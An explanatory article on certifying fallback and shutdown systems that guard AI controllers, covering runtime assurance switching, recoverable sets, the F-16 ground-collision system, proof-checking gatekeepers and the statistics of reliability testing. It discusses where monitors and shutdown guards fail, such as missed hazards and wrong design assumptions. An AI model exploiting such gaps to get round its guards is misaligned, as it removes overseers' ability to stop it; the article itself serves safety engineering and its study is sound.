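# Certifying fallback and shutdown systems for AI when the hazard distribution is unknown

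## What are fallback and shutdown systems, and what does certifying one mean?

A fallback or shutdown system is a second, simpler system that takes over from a main system, or switches it off, when something goes wrong. Reactors, aircraft and railways have had such backups for decades. Engineers now add them to machines run by artificial intelligence (AI), usually a neural network trained on examples, whose inner workings nobody understands in detail. Certifying the backup means showing a regulator, or whoever else decides, that it will work when needed. This is hard for rare extreme events because people have little experience of how often they happen or how severe they get.

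In late 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI software in control of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 fighter that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control schemes. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the AI pilots "completely unproven robots" in an interview with The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. He still rated every test flight low risk because the aircraft kept a system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet comes near one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Gray said the situation still looks bad for a moment after a trip, then slowly improves.

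Most systems of this kind have the same parts. A *monitor* compares the machine's state with a list of limits, and a *switch* takes control away from the AI. A *fallback controller*, here the routine that steadies the jet, then keeps the system in a *safe state* or brings it to one. A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing serious harm. For the X-62A, it is stable flight with a person at the controls, so the arrangement depends on having a trained pilot on board.

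The safety pilots could also disengage the AI themselves. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located, they never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. That reflects well on the AI but is little evidence that the switch works, because testing a backup requires creating the conditions that trigger it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes September 2024 flights that did this on the same jet with a later safety layer, which smoothly blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The layer passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits, although the pilot was a human and not an AI.

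Similar pairings have reached public roads. NVIDIA describes its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an AI driving system with a conventional safety system running in parallel. heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* reports that the AI model suggests how to drive and the conventional model checks those suggestions, while a human driver still supervises both.

### Keeping a service running, or ending it

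Some fallback systems keep a service running in a simpler form. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe an AI that ran the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, chose the settings that would use the least energy and sent them to a local control system, which checked them against its own constraints. If the AI broke a safety constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and the cooling industry's ordinary rules were available as a backup. Switching to the fallback would lose some of the energy savings but keep the servers cool.

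A *shutdown system* ends the service. For an AI system, it includes the equipment, software and procedures that stop the AI or cut off its ability to act. The idea comes from nuclear power. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes two protection systems at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. One is complex, with about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can "trip" the reactor, which then enters a safe state. The designers made the two so different to avoid a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several components, or a system and its backup, together. Such a failure is still possible because both teams may have misunderstood the same requirement.

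Nuclear plants generally combine the approaches. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an operational controller that runs the plant, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within safe limits while it continues generating, and a shutdown system that stops it if it violates safety parameters. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Shutdown also requires a safe state to stop in, which a reactor mostly has but an aircraft in flight does not.

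Any of these backups can fail by not acting when it should, or by acting when it should not. Engineers at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, analyse the two failures separately. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains that a missed action can let a hazard lead to unacceptable consequences, whereas a needless one mainly loses operating time. The engineers therefore design for missed actions first and then for acceptable availability. Acting too late also counts as a missed action, because even a perfectly reliable backup is useless once the damage is irreversible.

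### Guarding the AI instead of trusting it

Why put a plain, non-learned system behind an AI, instead of improving the AI until it needs no backup? Bloomfield and Rushby approach this through a model with four states: a system is working properly, in error, failed safely or failed unsafely. An error is a wrong value or configuration inside the system. It becomes a failure only when the system departs from what it should do, so there may be time to catch it. Engineers have a strategy for each step:

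- *Fault avoidance* means building the system so carefully that it seldom enters the error state at all.
- *Fault tolerance* brings it from error back to working order.
- *Failure management* steers a failure that nobody could prevent towards the safe kind, as when a faulty train comes to a halt and the operator takes it out of service.
- *Resilience* is recovery from an unsafe failure, for instance revising the signalling after a train crash. The losses may be considerable, and where the harm is irreversible there is nothing to recover to.

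In these terms, the cooling system's backup rules are a form of fault tolerance, and a reactor trip is a safe failure.

Makers of conventional safety-critical software rely mainly on fault avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for AI at present, because it requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but this is still far short of what assurance needs. People respond in two ways. The *trustworthiness* perspective seeks assurance for the AI component itself, through careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. The *dependability* perspective places as little trust as possible in the AI and guards it with simpler parts, at least some of which engineers can verify by ordinary methods.

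Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability perspective, and complain that work on trustworthiness often fails to assess realistically what harm could occur and how confident we must be that it won't. They concede that their own approach has a weakness, because a guard needs accurate information about the system's situation. If an AI-flown drone is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. But a self-driving car's guard must detect pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning, so the guard relies on the same untrusted technology. They therefore treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, along which designers choose how much to rely on the AI.

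*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving the AI itself the primary goal of being shut down. A non-learned shutdown system is different because it has to work whatever goals the AI turns out to have.

### What a certificate asserts

A usable certificate states what the backup does, the conditions under which it does it, and how confident the assessors are, because "this backup is safe" is too vague to certify. For example, a certificate for a jet might state with 95 per cent confidence that, from any speed and attitude within a listed range, the backup returns the aircraft to stable flight in all but one of every 10,000 activations.

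The conditions are part of the claim because hazards come from a machine's surroundings as much as from the machine itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but judges software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By the same logic, a shutdown mechanism that works in one data centre is not certified for another until someone has argued that the differences between them do not matter.

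That argument belongs in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case, and the British nuclear industry has used them formally since 1965. The top claim rests on narrower ones, which rest on tests, analyses and measurements. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that a proper case follows a system from early development to decommissioning. It criticises much of the work on safety cases for the most capable AI models for starting only when the model is finished. Developers then test the model, find no dangerous behaviour and conclude that they can release it. Aircraft makers also run tests, but their case rests largely on design decisions made before testing.

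According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assurance case should establish both how safe the system is and how sure the assessors can be of that. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example. If a safety system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, its assessors may claim with 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, because a system that failed once in 1,000 would pass that many tests only about one time in a hundred. The claim holds only if the testers recognise every failure and the tests match real use.

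Real assessments are less clear-cut. The original requirement for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was acceptable, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the simpler hard-wired system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, but Bishop and colleagues note that it was never clear how confident the regulators were that the system met it, or how confident they needed to be.

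### Demands, hazards and averages

A *demand* is an occasion on which the safety system has to act. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from those it will meet. This probability describes the program and its surroundings together. A bug produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances return, but, as Rushby explains in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, those circumstances arise at random. This answers the objection, once made by software engineers, that programs do not fail by chance.

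The *hazard distribution* is how often hazardous events of each kind and severity occur in the system's surroundings. When engineers cannot determine this distribution, they often choose a *design hazard*, the most severe event that the safety system must withstand. For a reactor building, this might be the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that could crash into it. The *margin* is how far beyond the design hazard the system still works. Some systems have almost no margin because they reach a *cliff edge*, a point at which a slightly more severe event causes a much worse outcome. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily list enough design hazards to cover the possible events.

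Littlewood and Rushby use a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss. This random variation is called aleatory uncertainty, and no amount of study removes it. But a real coin may be biased, and someone who has just picked it up does not know by how much. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks with every toss. A failure probability of one in 1,000 expresses aleatory uncertainty, and 99 per cent confidence in that figure expresses epistemic uncertainty. Extreme events are like a coin tossed once in a generation. Epistemic uncertainty about them could shrink in principle, but the tosses come too slowly.

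The trouble for certification lies in the words "drawn at random from those it will meet". If demands come in several kinds, then

$$\text{probability of failure on demand} = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of demands that are of kind $i$ and $f_i$ is the chance that the system fails on that kind. When the kinds are levels of severity, the values $f_i$ trace out the system's *fragility*, its probability of failure as a function of how severe the event is. Engineers can learn a good deal about the $f_i$ by studying and testing the equipment. The shares $w_i$ come from the world outside it.

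A hypothetical shutdown system fails once in 100,000 ordinary demands and in half of all extreme ones. If one demand in a million is extreme, it fails about once in 95,000 demands overall. If one in a hundred is extreme, the same system fails about once in 200. Testers who ran 4,602 ordinary demands would most likely see no failure in either case and would claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. In the second case, the actual rate would be five times that limit because the tests left out extreme demands, even though the testers' arithmetic was correct.

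When an AI is in control, the mix of demands on the safety system also depends partly on the AI. The X-62A's safety trips were proven with earlier control schemes, but a learned pilot may reach the 200 limits in combinations that those schemes never produced. A failure probability is an average over demands, so its value is unknown as long as the distribution of demands is unknown.

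## How can a simple controller make a complex AI system safe?

When the average chance of failure is unknown, one option is to prove that the fallback controller succeeds on every demand within a stated range. Its chance of failure $f_i$ is then zero for each kind of demand in that range, provided the equipment works and the proof's mathematical model is right. Nobody needs to know how often each of those kinds occurs, but the share of demands that fall outside the range is still unknown.

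Engineers call the arrangement that allows such proofs *runtime assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the proof does not depend on how the main controller works. It must hold even if the AI issues the worst possible command at every moment. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the AI without repeating the proof, and a more complex AI does not make the proof harder. Hobbs and colleagues still want developers to have some confidence in the main controller, and see the backup as an addition to that.

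### How the switch works

The simplest form is the *Simplex architecture*, which switches between two complete controllers. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller, in this case the AI, proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and works out whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe if the command went ahead.
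3. If it could, the switch passes the AI's command on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch gives control to the fallback controller, which engineers have verified in advance.
5. A release rule determines when the AI gets control back. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the machine is within limits again. A latched system waits for some further condition, such as a person checking the machine.

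The second step is the difficult one. Switching only when the machine is about to break a limit may be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. The switch must therefore happen while the machine is in a state from which the fallback can still keep it safe. Engineers call the set of these states the *recoverable set*.

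A popular switching rule simulates the AI's behaviour a short way ahead and switches to the fallback if the predicted path leaves the allowed states. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, because of inertia and delay, it may by then be too late for the fallback to prevent harm. The switch has to happen before the machine leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. Switching this early is safe, but it sometimes takes control away from an AI that would have caused no harm.

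The condition to prove is therefore about the moment of switching. Let $A$ be the set of allowed states, $S$ the set of states at which a switch may occur, and $W$ the set of disturbances that engineers have agreed to consider, such as gusts of wind up to a certain speed. If $x(t)$ is the machine's state $t$ seconds after the fallback takes over, they must show that

$$x(t) \in A \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0, \quad \text{for every } x(0) \in S \text{ and every disturbance in } W.$$

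*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) explicitly requires engineers to verify before deployment that every state at which the system might switch lies inside the fallback's safe domain. Its proof also assumes that switching is instantaneous, so anyone applying it to a real machine has to account for the delay separately.

For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance and store it. For a more complex one, the monitor can simulate the fallback during operation and check that it brings the machine to a state where it can safely remain, such as a car at rest, an aeroplane circling at a safe height or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it may become less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

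### Stopping a car on a road of unknown grip

Suppose an AI drives a car towards an obstacle, and the fallback controller does nothing except brake. If the car is moving at speed $v$, the brakes take $t$ seconds to act and the car then slows at a rate $b$, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a delay of half a second, the car travels 10 m before the brakes act. On a dry road where $b$ is 6 m/s², it needs another 33 m, or about 43 m in all. On ice where $b$ is 2 m/s², the total is 110 m. The recoverable set consists of every combination of speed and distance that leaves the car at least $d$ metres from the obstacle.

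A monitor that checks the distance only at intervals must switch somewhat earlier. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, requires that no command from the untrusted controller could take the machine out of the safe set within two checking intervals. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it must allow for 0.2 seconds of the worst driving the AI could do. If the AI accelerated at 3 m/s², the car would cover 4 m in that time and reach 20.6 m/s, from which it needs 46 m to stop on a dry road, so the monitor has to switch about 50 m from the obstacle. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) shows how software can generate proofs that a monitor checks often enough and that the system returns to a lower level of risk within a fixed time.

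The guarantee no longer holds if the road is more slippery than the engineers assumed. A guard designed for dry roads that brakes 43 m from an obstacle on ice will still be moving at about 16 m/s when it gets there. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees a stop only when $b$ is at least 6 m/s². A guard designed for ice would stop the car on both surfaces, but if its sensors reached only 43 m ahead, it would have to limit the car to about 12 m/s, even on a dry road. Wet ice can be even more slippery, and then this guard fails too. The worst road that engineers assume is their design hazard, and they can't use the proof to choose it. The car could instead measure the road's grip as it drives, but the guarantee would then depend on that measurement.

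The same limit appears in machines with more complicated motion. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, surround a path that the fallback can follow with a tube of radius $r$. Inside the tube, the fallback shrinks the distance to the path at a rate $\gamma$, so at the edge it pulls the machine inwards at a speed of $\gamma r$. A disturbance that pushes outwards at a speed of at most $\bar{d}$ cannot force the machine out as long as

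$$\bar{d} \le \gamma r.$$

For instance, if the tube extends 2 m from the path and $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second, the fallback can withstand a push of up to 1 m/s. Under a steady push of 0.6 m/s, the machine ends up within 1.2 m of the path. A push of 1.2 m/s may force it out of the tube, where the proof no longer applies. (In practice the "distance" combines position with other quantities such as speed.)

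Berrueta and colleagues tried this on a full-scale autonomous racing car in the rain, where the fallback repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limits of its grip. Their method needs an accurate model only of the fallback. This helps because models of a car are least reliable when its tyres are about to slide, and a racing AI often drives close to that point. But recovery also begins in these conditions, so the model of the fallback has to be good enough for the first moments of recovery. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from its model. Engineers can widen the model to cover a range of possible behaviour, but this shrinks the recoverable set.

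### Ground avoidance on the F-16

American F-16s began carrying a runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the pilot to recover. During the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

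The main controller in this case was a person, but engineers want the same arrangement for AI. Auto GCAS needed no cooperation from the pilot and no explanation of what had gone wrong. It is latched, meaning that it holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. It has to wait until late in a dive to act, because fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose and frequent interruptions would be a nuisance.

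The rescue is good evidence that the whole chain can work in a real emergency. But the hazard was a convenient one, because engineers can map mountains in advance and know very well how an F-16 responds to its controls. Standards for unmanned aircraft have adopted the general approach. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2017 edition of F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, as endorsing conventionally engineered parts to check complex functions during flight. They add that the assurance case must cover not only the main system but also the monitor and the fallback, which add complexity and can introduce new hazards.

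### Keeping a plan for when the AI goes blind

Many machines use AI to locate themselves as well as to decide what to do. If the AI's vision fails, the fallback may lose the information it needs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a system designed for this situation. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

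Their controller makes two plans at every step. The first is for the task and uses the neural network's estimate of the machine's position. The second uses only measurements that do not depend on the network, and it must end in a *recovery set*, a group of states where the machine can stay safe without vision. For a drone, these might be positions on the ground beside a road, and for an aircraft on a runway, they are the states where it is stopped. Both plans begin with the same action, so if a monitor finds at the next step that the network has become unreliable, the machine has already started the second plan and can carry out the rest.

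This changes how the machine behaves even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road without landing on it. It slowed down near the road and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side if it lost its vision. When a drone started looking for an escape route only after its vision failed, it came down on the road.

The monitor relies on an anomaly score, a number that tends to rise when images look unlike the network's training data. Sinha and colleagues calibrated it by running the system many times and recording the score at the moment when each vision failure began. They then set the alarm low enough to catch all but a chosen fraction $\delta$ of those failures. Their guarantee is

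$$P(\text{safe throughout a run}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{n+1} - D,$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded failures and $D$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the failures met in use differ from the recorded ones. The formula works for any distribution of failures, but $D$ is zero only if that distribution stays the same. The other assumptions are that disturbances such as wind stay within known limits and that the measurements used by the fallback are always accurate.

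Sinha and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. In a demonstration without the safety system, rain made the aircraft run off the runway in all 20 runs. With the system calibrated on 100 runs and the permitted risk set at 10 per cent, the aircraft stayed on the runway in all 900 test runs. More than 80 per cent of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed, so it seldom intervened unnecessarily.

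A 10 per cent risk is large for an aircraft, and reducing it requires many more recorded failures. Under the formula, engineers need at least nine recorded vision failures to guarantee a total risk of no more than 10 per cent, and at least 999 to guarantee no more than one in 1,000. With fewer, the monitor can meet that limit only by raising the alarm every time. Simulators can supply failures easily, but only of the kinds their programmers thought to include.

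A fallback can also intervene too soon. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose controller learns to compensate for faulty actuators, such as a thruster that pushes the wrong way. The controller discovers the fault during flight and needs time to adapt. A latched shield, which puts the spacecraft into a safe holding mode at the first sign of trouble and keeps it there, can prevent a capable controller from completing its task.

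Shojaei proposes a *recovery-deadline certificate*, which limits how long the controller has to recover. It uses a statistical technique called a split-conformal method. In general, engineers using this method can record recovery times in a separate batch of trials, then choose a deadline that a new recovery from the same distribution will meet with a stated probability. In the simulation, the certificate kept the learned controller in charge 94.5 per cent of the time while still catching failures to recover.

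The certificate depends on how familiar the faults are. Within the range of faults used in training, the controller recovered from about 98 per cent of those that reversed an actuator and 94 per cent of those that changed its strength. Outside that range, even a retrained version recovered from only 57 to 67 per cent, and giving it four times as much data from familiar conditions made it worse. Setting a deadline also does not prove that the system will be recoverable. Waiting until the deadline is safe only if the holding mode would still work then, and how long earlier recoveries took does not establish that.

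### Guards that need to recognise the hazard

The braking formula needs the distance to the obstacle, and on a public road a guard usually relies on machine learning to find that distance. This reliance is the main objection to the claim that a simple controller can guard an AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby separate a guard's knowledge into two parts. A *domain model* describes how things behave, such as how quickly cars brake, and engineers can write it down and check it. A *local model* describes what is around the machine now. If the local model omits a pedestrian, the guard will wrongly conclude that the road is clear, even if its calculations are correct. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems, notes the same weakness in monitoring generally, because a monitor has no independent record of the truth to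 compare with during operation.

A guard may also miss hazards it was not designed to detect. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, found that safety checks on the vehicle could not detect faults in its mission planning. They had to add another layer to reject commands the car could not carry out.

One option is to change the task so that the guard no longer needs learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track rather than a road shared with pedestrians and other vehicles. This makes the bus less flexible, but it allows engineers to verify the guard. Sinha and colleagues' method does something similar for a limited time, because its escape plan needs no vision once it has begun.

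The guard could also have its own, simpler perception system, such as conventional collision detection linked to an emergency brake. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this useful but incomplete, because forward collisions are only one kind of accident. They cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. Sudden braking is also not always the right response, and the AI may even have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brake. Some harm involves no collision, and San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

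When a guard has to use learned perception, engineers can reduce how much they trust any single part of it. They can use *diverse* sensors and networks, such as a camera and a radar, in the hope that one will detect a pedestrian the other misses. They can also divide the machine's operating conditions into narrow "micro" domains, so that the evidence for each applies to a well-defined situation. Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers of guards, in which each guard that uses some AI is backed by a simpler or different one, and the last is built and verified by conventional methods.

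A separate track or an escape plan that needs no vision can preserve the proof, within its assumptions. Diverse sensors are a weaker reply because they only make a missed hazard less likely. How much less likely depends on how often the sensors fail together, and fog may blind a camera and a laser scanner at once. Anyone who relies on diverse sensors must therefore estimate how common such conditions are, which depends on the unknown distribution that the proof was meant to avoid.

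### Gatekeepers that check proofs

Advocates of "Guaranteed Safe AI" want to extend the approach to much more general AI systems. In a typical proposal, the AI must submit every plan with a proof that the plan satisfies a written safety specification, according to a mathematical model of the world. A small program called a *gatekeeper* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the plan goes ahead; otherwise, a verified backup controller takes over.

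This approach is attractive mainly because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The AI can be arbitrarily large and opaque because the gatekeeper only needs to check its proof. Software engineers already do this with *proof-carrying code*, where a program comes with evidence of its safety that others can check. Working versions exist in robotics too. *Planning to Stop* (2026) describes earlier methods that verify a robot's planned path together with a safe backup, and offers its own certificates for robots that must come to a stop, with an emergency brake as the safe way to abort. Its guarantee covers a limited motion over a declared period, and holds only if the calculated boundaries are valid and the real controller behaves as the certificate specifies.

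Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative and classify them as fault avoidance, the strategy that depends on understanding the AI. Advocates can answer that a gatekeeper examines the AI's plan and doesn't need to understand the AI. That answer is fair but incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that conventional software can often check an AI's actions against a model written by people. The two sides disagree about how much of the world such a model can cover.

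*Science of Safe AI* identifies two obstacles to formal verification. Verification is difficult for large systems, and it often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning, such as "do not mislead the user", because nobody has a formula for them. A rule like "stay 30 metres from the other aircraft" is easy to write as an equation. Better tools for finding proofs would reduce only the first obstacle. A proof also has the same flaw as the dry-road guard on ice if its specification is wrong or its model leaves out the relevant part of the world.

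Advocates might reply that a model can be cautious instead of complete, and include every outcome its designers cannot rule out. This works for a car, where an engineer can assume the road is icy and accept a lower speed. In a model of an economy or a computer network, so many outcomes might remain possible that the gatekeeper would reject almost every plan. The proposals look most promising where the model comes from physics and the system has a known safe state to return to. A data centre's cooling system meets both conditions. For an AI that writes software for strangers, it is much less clear which states are allowed or what a backup controller should do.

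## How much can testing and simple design prove?

Proving that a fallback works requires a mathematical model of the machine and of whatever may disturb it. Many fallbacks have no such model, so engineers run them many times and count the failures. Even if they find none, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a backup fails on a random demand with probability $p$, and the outcome of one demand has no influence on the next. Its chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would be a 5 per cent fluke:

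$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 tests, or about 46,000 for 99 per cent confidence. Testing on this scale is sometimes feasible. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, put the limit for the protection software at Sizewell B in the early 1990s at a few thousand tests, and mention 50,000 for a newer reactor proposed for Britain. ("Pfd" is short for probability of failure on demand.)

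The tests have to come from the *operational profile*, which is the mix of demands, in the right proportions, that the system will meet in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. Nobody knows the operational profile for rare extreme events. The system also must not change in any way over time, as it does when a memory slowly fills up.

Mechanical engineers can often get round this by testing under a heavier load than they expect, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that such testing rarely works for software because software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, not under too great a load. They knew of no way to measure how "stressful" a program's environment is, and so no way to convert a test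 result from one setting to another.

If one of $n$ tests fails and engineers leave the fault alone, the 95 per cent limit on the failure probability rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. But they will normally repair the fault, and the earlier tests then no longer apply to the changed program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be another long run without failures.

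### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Rushby show how to derive a failure rate from this requirement. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, each of those 100 types of failure may occur at most about once in a billion hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour.

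Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record says about such a target. They considered an observer with no other knowledge of the system, who has watched it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. For that observer, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Setting $t$ equal to $t_0$ gives one half, so a thousand failure-free hours support only even odds of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion, which would take about 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running side by side, it would take more than a century.

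Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would shorten the testing time. It does not help enough, because frequent faults appear early and the remaining ones hardly ever appear. They took the record of bugs removed from one experimental program and extended the trend until the projected failure rate was low enough for a ten-hour flight. Reaching that rate required 23 fixes, and the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

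Butler and Finelli's calculations suggest that a shutdown system may need much less testing if it rarely has to act. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so it must respond correctly at least 36,000 times an hour. A system that acts once a month has far fewer chances to fail. If each test took a tenth of a second, their formula gives an expected test time of 16 days for the same target. They considered this optimistic, since systems that act less often usually take longer to run and someone has to check every answer. A demand on a reactor's protection system, for instance, is a sequence of changing temperatures and pressures that runs from the first departure from safe operation until shutdown.

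Computers have since made long simulations much easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this moves the limits, but deny that they ever set a fixed one such as $10^{-4}$. As the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the judgement of each result can be trusted. For extreme hazards, these doubts include whether the assumed mix of events is right.

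### What prior confidence adds

The even-odds result applies to an observer who knows only the test record. Someone who has proved a short program correct, or checked every line of it, knows more. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets assessors count that knowledge without overstating it. It builds on Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising a degree of belief given new evidence.

Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before any testing, that the system has no faults that could make it fail. If it does have faults, let $q$ be its probability of failure on each demand. The chance that it survives $n$ demands, as Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, sets out, is

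$$\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n.$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, while the first stays constant because a system without faults never fails.

Now suppose that the system has handled $r$ demands without a failure. The chance that it handles $m$ more is at least

$$\min_q \; \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{r+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{r}}.$$

The assessor doesn't have to estimate how often a faulty version would fail, because the formula uses whichever $q$ is worst for the claim. A large $q$ would probably have caused a failure during testing, and a tiny one would seldom cause a failure afterwards, so the worst value lies in between. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the general solution, which also covers test records that include failures and assessors who can state their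 confidence in several ranges of failure probability.

Suppose a backup has passed 10,000 tests, and an assessor was 95 per cent confident before the tests that it had no faults. The table shows the chance that the backup fails at least once in the demands that follow. The first column of results assumes that every failure probability was equally likely before the tests. The other two columns give upper limits on the chance of failure.

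| Further demands | 10,000 tests, no prior knowledge | 95% prior confidence, no tests | 95% prior confidence and 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 5% | 3.6% |

The same 10,000 tests count for far more when there is a good reason to expect no faults. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, $n$ failure-free hours alone give even odds of another $n$, but 95 per cent prior confidence that the system has no faults lets them support a prediction of about $10n$ more. Most of the support for that prediction comes from the assessor's prior confidence, since the bottom row of the table shows that the tests lower the limit on the probability of failure over 100,000 demands only from 5 to 3.6 per cent. Tests lower the limit more over short periods, which is why some schemes certify a system for a short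 time and renew the certificate as experience accumulates.

Salako and Muhammad stress that the most conservative assumptions for one claim may not be the most conservative for another, so an assessor must repeat the calculation for each. The formula also assumes that demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite results in which small departures from independence made a significant difference. Extreme events often cluster, as when aftershocks follow an earthquake.

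The argument then depends on where the 95 per cent comes from. It could come from a good record on earlier projects, but building that record is slow. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nobody had any prior opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 95 per cent this way takes 18 successes in comparable projects, where success means that the product was free of faults. Formal proof is more promising, because it can rule out whole classes of fault. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

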